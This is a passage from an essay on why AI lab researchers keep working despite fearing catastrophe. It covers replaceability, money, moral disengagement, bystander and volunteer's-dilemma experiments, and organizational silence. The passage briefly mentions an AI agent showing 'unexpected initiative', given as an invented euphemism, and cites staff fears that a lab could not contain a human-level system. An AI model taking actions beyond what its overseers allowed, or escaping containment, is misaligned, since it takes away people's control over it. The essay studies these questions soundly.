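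Most people exposed to the risk have had no say in it. A patient may accept a dangerous operation in the hope of a cure, but a surgeon may not make that decision for strangers. Defenders of continuing can answer that people never consented to the diseases AI might cure either, and that no large technology has had everyone's agreement. This answer is more convincing for ordinary risks, which governments can regulate and survivors can reconsider, than for extinction.

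Researchers can also go wrong by counting benefits and harms differently. A critic of MacAskill, writing on the blog of Oxford University's Uehiro Centre, observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share that responsibility with others. But replaceability applies to both. If a replacement would do 90% of an engineer's work, 90% of the resulting cures would also happen without her, so she cannot take full credit for the cures while accepting responsibility for only a tenth of the risk.

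### Influence from inside

Carlsmith thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or play an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment, but he joined the company anyway. He argued that working inside a frontier lab might be the best way for him to make AI safer, though he said he was uncertain. He expected to speak more openly than most of his colleagues about the dangers and the need for regulation. According to a summary of his post, he also promised to leave if his impact, his freedom to speak or his assessment of the risk warranted it.

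The strongest form of this argument applies even if the company is not good. Somebody will write the document that shapes how Claude behaves, and a person who has studied the dangers for years may write a better one. People inside the company also make decisions about testing a model or delaying its release, often before outsiders know the model exists.

One objection is that the company may change researchers more than they change it. MacAskill, who raises this problem for idealists in lucrative professions, suggests they announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Carlsmith's promise does this to some extent, but he will decide for himself whether its conditions have been met, after months or years among colleagues who chose to stay. A promise to leave if the company trained a certain kind of model without a certain test would be easier for others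 to check.

Owning shares in the company also makes a researcher's warnings harder to judge. A warning about extinction, for example, can sound like an advertisement for a powerful product. One commenter on Carlsmith's post considered whether a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but concluded that people who address the public should still avoid such interests, because listeners struggle to tell what is good for the company.

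MacAskill also uses the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. Most AI researchers who copied him would have to deceive their colleagues. Glover considers a weapons scientist who plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, and warns that someone who deceives his colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. An insider who rejects deception has to rely on persuasion, which works only if managers are willing to listen.

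### Work that adds no danger

Samuel Marks does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. If his work succeeds, he may not need to defend doing it. But safety work can also help a company sell its models or release them sooner. It makes people safer if the company would otherwise have released the same model on the same day with weaker safeguards, but it may bring the danger closer if the company would otherwise have had to wait.

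People who do capabilities work can argue, as some interviewees did, that their contribution is too minor or too early to matter. This is sometimes true. A method that nobody uses adds no risk, and a better way to read medical scans may have nothing to do with frontier models. The argument is weaker for engineers who make those models cheaper to train. Parfit describes fishermen on a lake who each catch a few more fish than they should. Each thinks his effect on any other fisherman is too small to matter, but after a few seasons none of them can feed his children. An engineer whose improvement saves 1% of a training budget has a similarly small effect, but dozens of such improvements can pay for a much more capable model.

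### Arguments and motives

An argument for staying can be sound even if it is not the reason someone stays. An engineer might be right that a careless person would replace her, yet stay mainly because she enjoys the work. That motive would not weaken the argument, but it would give her a reason to check it more carefully, because she would like it to be true.

Money could be a powerful motive. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have $20 million in shares. Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Martin thinks investors also put strong pressure on executives, even those who sincerely want to slow down, and AI stocks did fall after the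 September calls for restraint. But companies do not always give in to this pressure. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale.

High pay also affects the replacement argument. MacAskill notes that morally controversial jobs often have to pay more because fewer people want them. A lab that offers enough money can therefore fill almost any post, so an engineer who says someone else would take her job may be right largely because of the salary.

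There is less evidence about other motives. Visa rules may keep some foreign researchers in their jobs, but no survey appears to show how many. Curiosity probably matters too, since interesting problems attracted many of CSET's respondents to defence-funded work. However, CSET did not ask people who feared a catastrophe why they stayed.

The dates when worried researchers resign would reveal more about why they had stayed than their explanations do. If they stay for their shares, resignations should rise just after employees gain full ownership of a large block of shares. If they stay because they think AI is safer in their lab's hands than in a rival's, resignations should rise when the lab breaks a safety commitment or a rival becomes more careful. Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares, and earlier critics probably left after receiving theirs, but a few well-known cases cannot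 show which explanation is right. The labs have records that could show this, but do not appear to have published them.

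## Experiments on moral disengagement and shared responsibility

An engineer who says somebody else would take her job if she quit may be right, but the thought is also comforting and can spare her from examining what she does. Psychologists have described many such thoughts, and both they and economists have tested how people behave when others share responsibility for an outcome. Few if any participants were AI researchers, so the experiments can show that an effect exists but not how strong it is inside a frontier lab.

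### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, explains how considerate people can take part in atrocities without giving up their moral standards. People usually avoid doing what they think is wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Bandura argues that this self-censure works only when it is activated, and he describes eight ways people prevent that. The remarks in the last column of the table are invented.

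| Mechanism | What the person does | What an AI developer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the conduct as serving a worthy cause | "Every month we wait, people die of diseases this could cure." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | "The agent showed some unexpected initiative." |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares it with something worse | "You should see how little testing our competitors do." |
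| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes it to an authority | "Leadership decides what we train. I keep the run stable." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it over many people | "Six hundred people worked on that model." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | "All I did was cut the training bill by 2%." |
| Dehumanization | Stops seeing the victims as people | "At our scale they're just traffic." |
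| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | "Anyone who falls for a cloned voice wasn't paying attention." |

Bandura considers the first three mechanisms the most powerful when combined, because they can replace guilt with pride. An engineer who thinks she is saving humanity from a reckless competitor has a reason to work harder. Bandura also distrusts judgments that a harm will prevent a greater one, because they rest on guesses about the future, and people tend to exaggerate threats that would justify an option they already favour. Someone who wants to build a powerful model may therefore overestimate how careless competitors are.

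Other mechanisms depend on how organizations divide up work. When each person does one small, harmless-looking task, their attention moves from whether the work is right to how well it is going. Bandura gives the example of a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions and told himself that he "wasn't the executioner". At first he thought about the deaths when he got home, but eventually the work became "just another job". Frontier labs also divide work finely, and each model usually improves on the last by a limited amount, so an engineer could get used to a level of danger that would have alarmed her when she joined.

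Conscientiousness does not protect against this. Bandura observes that the most useful subordinates feel a strong duty to their superiors but hardly any accountability for the effects of their own actions. An engineer with a strong sense of responsibility can stay up all night to rescue a failing training run without ever asking whether the company should be training the model.

Bandura's evidence on distance seems especially relevant to AI. He cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give a man what they believed were painful electric shocks. When the man was out of sight in another room, 65% obeyed to the end, but only 30% did when they had to hold his hand against a shock plate. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are more distant than Milgram's, since nobody can see or hear them and the catastrophe may never happen.

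Dehumanization fits AI researchers less well. Bandura's examples are soldiers and torturers who think of their victims as animals, whereas a researcher who fears extinction counts herself and her family among the possible victims. In an experiment by Bandura's team, participants who supervised problem-solvers gave stronger shocks (which nobody actually received) to people described as less than human. They also gave stronger shocks when a group set the level jointly than when each supervisor was personally responsible, and only this second result has an obvious counterpart in an AI lab.

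The theory is hard to apply here, mainly because any of the remarks in the table could be true. Six hundred people may have worked on the model, and competitors may do less testing. In Bandura's cases, nearly everyone agrees that the conduct was wrong, so the justifications are easy to recognize as excuses. But AI researchers disagree about whether capabilities work is wrong, and calling an argument for it "moral disengagement" assumes that it is. A fairer test is whether the person applies the argument consistently. Someone who accepts "we are more careful than the others" from her own company but dismisses it from a rival is probably using it as an excuse.

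### Scores and conduct

Some people use these mechanisms more readily than others. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) developed a short questionnaire to measure this tendency. They tried 74 statements on 454 employed adults and, after further testing, kept eight, one for each mechanism. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The statement for distortion of consequences is "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal". Another is that people should not be held accountable for questionable acts if an authority figure told them to commit them.

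The team then compared people's scores with several kinds of misconduct. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scores don't help predict misconduct, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly.

| Conduct | People assessed | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, lying and stealing, by their own account | About 240 US undergraduates | 0.31 |
| Saying they would send a client a fraudulent fax | 258 MBA students | 0.23 |
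| Blaming a subordinate to protect their own bonus, in a role-play | 225 US undergraduates | 0.23 |
| Misconduct at work, reported by a supervisor | 128 employees | 0.47 |
| Misconduct at work, reported by a coworker | 129 employees | 0.52 |

The score accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in the fax case and 27% in the coworkers' reports, based on the squared correlations, so most of the variation remains unexplained. In the fax case, students imagined they were junior traders whose boss wanted them to mislead a client, and 18% said they would send the fax. Each extra point on the scale roughly doubled the odds, so a student with an 18% chance of sending it would have about a 32% chance with a score one point higher. These predictions are useful by the standards of personality research, and they held after Moore and colleagues accounted for traits such as empathy and a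 tendency to feel guilt.

The correlations also do not prove that the excuses come before the misconduct. The undergraduates reported how often they had *ever* cheated or stolen, so some may have adopted a relaxed attitude afterward. The employees, who were 26 on average, were management students or friends and relatives the students had invited. Each employee chose the coworker who would report on them.

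A frontier lab could give its staff the questionnaire, but the scores would be hard to interpret because the questionnaire measures a general habit rather than what people tell themselves about a particular job. Its eight statements concern matters such as rumours, borrowed property and inflated credentials. A scrupulously honest engineer would score low but could still tell herself that her part in a dangerous project was too small to matter.

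*Moral Disengagement at Work* (Newman, Le and colleagues, 2020) describes continuing debates about how to define and measure moral disengagement and how it develops. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) argues that studies of individuals miss an organizational component, because employees often act together in ways that benefit their employer and harm its customers. On that view, a lab could adopt shared justifications even if it hired people unusually reluctant to make excuses.

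### Witnesses to an emergency

Diffusion of responsibility is the best tested of the eight mechanisms, mostly in experiments on whether people help a stranger. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted this research. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched for half an hour without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. Commentators blamed urban apathy, but Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the presence of so many witnesses had made each one less likely to help.

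They put each of 72 students alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some thought they were the only person listening, while others thought one or four other students could also hear him.

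| Other witnesses, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness in such a group would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of *n* witnesses acts with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With five witnesses at 31% each, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Each person in the large group was far less likely to help, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure was about the same. Help would have come later, however. After 45 seconds, a single witness would have gone for help about half the time, while none of the participants who believed there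 were five witnesses had done so.

Those who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked anxiously whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still deciding whether to help, torn between shame at not helping and fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment. Personality questionnaires, including measures of social responsibility and manipulativeness, did not predict who helped. A person's situation can therefore matter more than their character, so silent AI researchers may care as much as outspoken ones.

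Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it smaller and more variable. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of all people would help when alone, about 36% would help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, probably because people recognize a dangerous emergency sooner. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were real participants instead of accomplices told to do nothing.

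Footage from public security cameras is more encouraging about what happens to victims. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, pull someone away or comfort a victim, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. The team counted even a calming gesture as intervening, and all the footage came from city-centre entertainment and business districts.

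Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to act if no other bystanders had been present, so the recordings do not refute the bystander effect. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so about three quarters did nothing even though somebody nearly always helped. One or two helpers may be enough for a person under attack, but whether they are enough for AI risk depends on what needs doing. A single employee can tell the board or a regulator about a hidden test result, but cannot stop a training run by stopping work.

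### The volunteer's dilemma

Groups can delay or fail to act without any failure of conscience. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game in which rational people produce the same result, and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had found. Each of *n* people gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Whoever acts bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same time without talking.

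Suppose everyone does nothing with the same probability *q*. A person who acts is sure of getting *b* − *c*. A person who does nothing gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 of the others also do nothing, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so the expected gain from doing nothing is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If acting paid better, everyone would act, and if doing nothing paid better, nobody would. The situation is stable only when the two are equal:

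*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

Each person therefore acts with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows both probabilities when *c* is a tenth of *b*.

| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
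| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

In this model, a larger group leaves the victim worse off because it is more likely that nobody acts, although that chance never rises above *c*/*b*. The members don't benefit from the group's size either. Acting and waiting are equally good for them, so each can expect *b* − *c*, the same as a person would get by acting alone.

Suppose 100 AI engineers have each discovered that a model is dangerous, and each thinks preventing the disaster is worth 1,000 times what they would lose by reporting it. If one report would certainly work, the formula gives a chance of only about one in 1,000 that all 100 stay silent, so free-riding alone can't explain widespread silence about a catastrophe that one report would prevent. But if they think a report has a 1% chance of changing anything, its expected benefit is only ten times the loss, and the chance of universal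 silence is about 10%, as in the table. If they think the chance is less than one in 1,000, the loss outweighs the expected benefit and nobody reports. Doubt that speaking up would work can therefore matter more than the number of colleagues who might do it instead.

People do better in this game than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula implies, but that it was also rarer for nobody to volunteer. The researchers could explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices, which makes a larger group more likely to include at least one volunteer.

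Some people also want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a small group received $10 except one member. Any of the others could give up $1 (or, in other sessions, $4) so that this person received the rest of a $10 payment, and only the first volunteer would pay. Participants had 30 seconds to decide and could not see whether others had volunteered. Someone who only wanted the person to get the money would wait until the last moment, in case another volunteer came first. Those who volunteered immediately apparently wanted to do it themselves.

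When helping cost $1, 22% of participants volunteered immediately if they would remain anonymous, and 36% did if the experimenter would name the donor to the room. When it cost $4, those figures were 15% and 19%. The higher cost also roughly doubled the share who would not help even when nobody else could, from about 20% to about 40%. If 15% of people are eager volunteers, a random group of ten will have none about a fifth of the time, while a group of 100 will almost always have at least one.

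Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people are enough to solve the problem unless it needs widespread participation. People ask AI researchers both to warn the public and to slow development by refusing work, either of which would cost them far more than $4. A lab with hundreds of staff probably contains somebody willing to warn the public despite the personal consequences, as Jacob Coxon did. A slowdown would need a large share of the staff to refuse, including the many who would rather somebody else went first.

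### Markets, groups and delegation

Experiments in which people earn money by doing harm match a capabilities researcher's situation more closely than bystander experiments do, because the researcher contributes to the danger and receives a salary for it, while bystanders did not cause the emergency they witness. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let students in Germany choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. If a student took the money, the experimenters had the mouse gassed. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have died, so the study saved some of them.

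Of the students who decided alone, 46% took the €10. In another version of the experiment, one student, the seller, had a mouse and another, the buyer, had €20, and they could bargain over how to split the money. If they made a deal, the mouse died. In this version, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were. A seller in that market who refused on principle might not save a mouse, because the buyer could turn to another seller, just as a lab can hire someone else if one researcher turns down a job.

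Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken moral standards. Traders share the guilt with a partner, see others making deals and have prices to think about. But the traders had ten rounds to give in, while students who decided alone chose only once, so repetition may explain part of the difference. If so, repetition would also be relevant to AI, because engineers decide every morning whether to keep working and need to refuse only once to leave.

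With Thomas Neuber, the same economists then studied groups in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Eight students decided at the same time whether to take money. If even one took it, eight mice died. A student's choice was therefore pivotal, or decisive, only if the other seven all refused. Students were significantly more likely to take the money in these groups than when each decided alone about one mouse.

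If each of the other seven were as likely to take the money as a student deciding alone, all seven would refuse only about 1.3% of the time. By giving up €10, the eighth student would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse when deciding alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech asked participants how likely they thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome, checked the answers against those of observers with nothing at stake, and found that these beliefs were a main cause of the effect. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with a charity, and it grew stronger when people took part again.

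The rule that one person's choice kills all the mice resembles the race between AI companies more than the situation of staff inside one. If any developer can cause a catastrophe, people at a careful company may feel that its restraint protects nobody. Many of the students who took the money had correctly judged that refusing would probably achieve nothing, which is the replaceability argument on a small scale, so the experiment does not show that they were making excuses. It does show that people act on this reasoning when real lives and money are at stake, and that a group can reach a result that many of its members would have rejected if each had decided alone.

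People can also escape blame by delegating. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. The first person could divide money equally, 5 units each, or give 9 each to herself and a second person and 1 each to the other two. She could also let the second person choose. The other two could then pay to punish either of them. When the first person made the unfair choice herself, they punished mainly her. When she delegated and the second person chose unfairly, they punished mainly him, although she could easily have guessed what he would do. Bartling and Fischbacher found that avoiding blame was a powerful motive for delegating.

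The experiment covers blame that shifts from the person in charge to the person who carries out the choice. An executive who sets a deadline and leaves the safety testing to a team could shift blame in the same way. The result does less to excuse an engineer who says that management decided, because the punishers held the person who made the final choice responsible. However, that person could choose fairly without losing much, and an engineer who has been given an instruction often can't.

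### Colleagues who can talk

AI researchers can talk to each other every day, whereas Darley and Latané's participants could not, and neither the volunteer's dilemma nor the group experiment with mice allows discussion. Researchers can agree who will raise a concern, which removes the volunteer's dilemma, or go to management together so that no one person takes the whole risk. They also know one another, and Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who were not strangers.

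Talking can also make inaction more likely. If everyone in a meeting hides their worry, each will conclude that the others see no problem. The effect was larger when accomplices deliberately did nothing, which suggests that seeing calm, passive people strongly influences others. A new employee at a frontier lab sees hundreds of intelligent colleagues working as normal, including some who put the risk of extinction at 10%.

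The harm from AI differs from the harms in these experiments in ways that probably make the effects stronger. A seizure is happening now and a mouse will certainly die, but an AI catastrophe may be years away or may never come, and no particular day's work will clearly have caused it. Even in the seizure experiment, 26 of the 65 participants who filled in a checklist said they had not known exactly what was happening, and such uncertainty gives people a reason to wait. But AI researchers have years to decide instead of minutes. Nobody in the seizure experiment acted after the first three minutes if they hadn't already, while people do leave AI labs after working there for a long time.

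Darley and Latané also asked participants whether the other witnesses had affected them. Those who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them but had not been influenced by them, although the response rates show a large effect. AI researchers who honestly explain why they stay may be equally unable to tell how much their colleagues' behaviour has influenced them.

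## Engineers in large organizations

Most people who build AI work for an organization that chooses their projects and can punish them for objecting. Experiments on bystanders and mice leave out this control, but engineers describe it in detail in interviews. Their accounts suggest two ways a decent person can end up contributing to harm at work. Some engineers never see the harm as their concern because their task is so far removed from it. Others see it clearly but lack the power to prevent it or are afraid to try.

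### How a component loses its owner

Software engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that each do one job. Engineers using a module need to know what it does but not how it works, so thousands of people can build on each other's code without talking. Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that this habit also affects what engineers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, all but one of them men, from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone in another team or company should deal with it.

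Widder and Nafus give the example of a surveillance camera that detects people at the edge of a power plant. The vision model inside it might start as a method in an academic paper. Programmers then add the method to an open-source library, along with a trained model that anyone can download. A systems integrator, a company that makes separate products work together, trains the model further on the plant's equipment, and the plant's staff may adapt it again. If the camera misses an intruder, at least four groups contributed to the failure, and none of them built the whole system.

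Interviewees who worked at similar stages of other products explained why they thought responsibility lay elsewhere. An academic working near the start had found a better way to optimize models. He was pleased that it had endless uses, and could think of no particular use that worried him. An engineer in the middle had assembled a translation demo from existing parts. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead near the end, at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients, was glad that other staff handled customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

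Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, and he did not seem to be making excuses. Bandura's mechanisms describe how people silence their consciences, so they do not apply to an engineer whose job has never raised the question. Another interviewee said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

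Dividing the work can also hide a risk from people who would have acted on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may keep what it knows confidential or may not realize it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so no supplier could find them by examining its own part. After something goes wrong, each company can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

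A frontier lab both trains and sells its models, and an engineer there knows which model her code will go into. But even within one company, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), it can become impossible to identify anyone who must answer for the outcome when several teams or levels of management share responsibility.

Widder and Nafus's interviewees also believed that developers gain control over a system's effects as its range of uses narrows, so the people closest to the final use should do the most to prevent harm. This is reasonable for a biased translation but nearly backwards for a loss of control over AI, where the danger comes from how capable the model is. The engineers who train the model determine its capability, and a hospital that later uses it can do almost nothing to change that. An engineer who brings the usual habits of software development to pretraining will therefore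 wrongly expect the people who later use the model to prevent the harm.

### Up to the client and down to the user

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners' projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. All 21 considered ethics an important part of their work, but they placed much of the responsibility for it on others.

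The engineers passed some of the responsibility up to lawmakers, employers and clients. One said that an organization first asks whether a project is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another was sure their company was highly ethical but couldn't remember what its motto stood for. The engineers passed more of the responsibility down to users, who may do unexpected things with a product, and to the AI systems themselves, which can change after release in ways nobody fully predicts.

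The practitioners kept responsibility for technical choices, because nobody above them understood those choices well enough to make them. But the client sets the goal, knowing less about the model than the practitioner does and not knowing what it will do to reach that goal. One interviewee described data scientists who are told to maximize clicks and profit, and whose company's advertisements end up on a neo-Nazi site that nobody meant to support. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often didn't realize how many ethical decisions they were making.

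Distance from the people affected seems to matter here too. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. One who worked on healthcare AI, however, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

Engineers sometimes have good reason to pass responsibility upwards. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to act, and a government can restrain all the companies in its country at once, which no engineer can do. But Orr and Davis observe that regulation has struggled to keep up with AI. When an engineer relies on a law that nobody has written yet, no one takes over the responsibility.

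### What worried engineers did

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when engineers do see a problem. The researchers asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, without defining "ethical". Between May and August 2022, 115 people responded, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through Twitter, message boards, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. People with a concern to report were the most likely to reply, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such concerns are.

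The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The published list does not include AI escaping human control, but the survey closed before ChatGPT was released. The outcome depended heavily on how much of the employer's business the concern called into question.

| Object of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake |
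| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which would have denied some people insurance | The client rejected the engineer's fix, a manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
| A product | A telecoms device that the engineer suspected was for government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless to change it and worked less |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought objecting would mean asking the founders to close the company |

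The first two examples come from the same engineer. His warning about the cranes succeeded because a series of accidents had made everyone nervous, whereas the insurance client told him she didn't care. The two cases differed in his employer's interests rather than in his conscience.

Reporting a fault in a safety test at a frontier lab is like reporting the crane bug, and managers will probably be grateful. Objecting to training more capable models at all is like objecting to payday lending.

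Some engineers got their way by giving managers a reason other than their real one. One researcher feared that software for identifying people from their faces would be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, telling them that the team was too short-staffed for the harder project. Others deliberately did poor work or asked for a transfer. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered.

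The study also describes real cases that bear on the argument that someone else would do the work. One respondent refused a contract, saw the company hire another person, and felt it would have been better to accept and do the work badly. But a contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project, and another interviewee doubted that the remaining team could finish without him. Whether refusing makes a difference evidently varies from job to job. At a frontier lab with hundreds of applicants, most people who refused would probably be replaced, though perhaps not the few most experienced.

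Money was a common obstacle, especially for people with families to support. One engineer found it easier to act after receiving life insurance money when his father died. Another said that Indian workers on H-1B visas who lose a job often have to take whatever is available. People found it hard to speak up under hostile managers, but also under friendly ones, because it is awkward to accuse a boss one likes. One interviewee found that working remotely helped, because he cared less about his manager's opinion. If this is typical, objecting could be harder in a close-knit lab with a strong sense of mission than in a more impersonal one.

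Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time, so the study offers little direct evidence about frontier labs, whose staff are better paid and easily find other jobs. It does show that even people in a well-paid profession often felt powerless. Many also stay in jobs they have doubts about. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at the company where they still worked.

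### Organizational silence

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase for employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. They treat it as a group phenomenon rather than a collection of individual failures of courage. Employees talk to each other, see what happens to people who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. The belief can spread from one subject to others, so a team that has seen a colleague punished for questioning a deadline may also keep quiet about a failed test. If silence makes people feel helpless, they may eventually stop caring.

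*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up at work. The table lists their reasons for staying silent, including the consequences they feared. Many people gave several reasons.

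| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Being labelled a troublemaker, complainer or similar | 30% |
| Unreceptive organization or culture | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| Unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

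The 85% is almost the same as the 82% in the 2026 Movchan poll of AI workers, so that poll gives little reason to think people at AI companies are unusually likely to keep quiet. The 85% also includes people who kept quiet about minor matters. The interviewees most often kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's poor performance, and only 20% mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. They had also volunteered for a study about talking to superiors, which may have attracted people with bad experiences.

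More people feared being labeled negatively or damaging a relationship than feared losing a job or promotion. Milliken and colleagues explain that a person known as a troublemaker loses colleagues' trust, then their help and information, and finally the ability to do the job well. A law against retaliation can stop a company from firing an engineer, but it can't make her colleagues keep trusting her or inviting her to meetings.

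Rank also affects whether employees speak up. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. NYU Stern also summarizes three later studies, one in a laboratory and two using surveys, in which Morrison and two colleagues linked silence to employees' feeling that they had little power compared with others at work.

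Lab employees described a similar fear in early 2024 to Gladstone AI, which was writing a report on AI risks for the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain a system as capable as a human, which it expected to build soon. Gladstone's chief executive said that many who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly.

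An employee can respect this reason for her own silence, since she can tell herself she is saving her influence for a more important decision. But if she always thinks a later decision will matter more, she will never use that influence. Gladstone chose which anonymous remarks to publish, and the article doesn't say how many of the 200 worked at labs, so the report shows that some people had such fears but not how many.

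### Whether colleagues are worried too

People who keep quiet about their worries can mislead one another. In pluralistic ignorance, each person in a group is privately worried but assumes the others aren't, because they seem calm.

Most employees in the 2003 study did not have this problem. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Milliken and colleagues counted only employees who gave some evidence for this, such as what colleagues had told them in private. These employees kept quiet even though they knew others agreed with them, so they were afraid of their bosses or thought speaking up was useless.

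The evidence from AI is similar. Michael and colleagues' respondents correctly estimated, on average, how divided their peers were over releasing risky systems. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed generally said their coworkers saw the risks of automated AI research much as they did. Pluralistic ignorance seems more likely in universities, where one interviewee thought people avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Lab staff discuss it openly and can see which colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

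Lab employees could still be wrong about what their colleagues would do. An engineer may know that half her team is worried but assume that none of them would stop work, while they assume the same about her. Talking about risk in general would not correct this mistake, because people can discuss extinction every day without saying under what conditions they would refuse an assignment. The conditional pledge proposed on LessWrong would reveal those conditions.

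### A community with its own moral case

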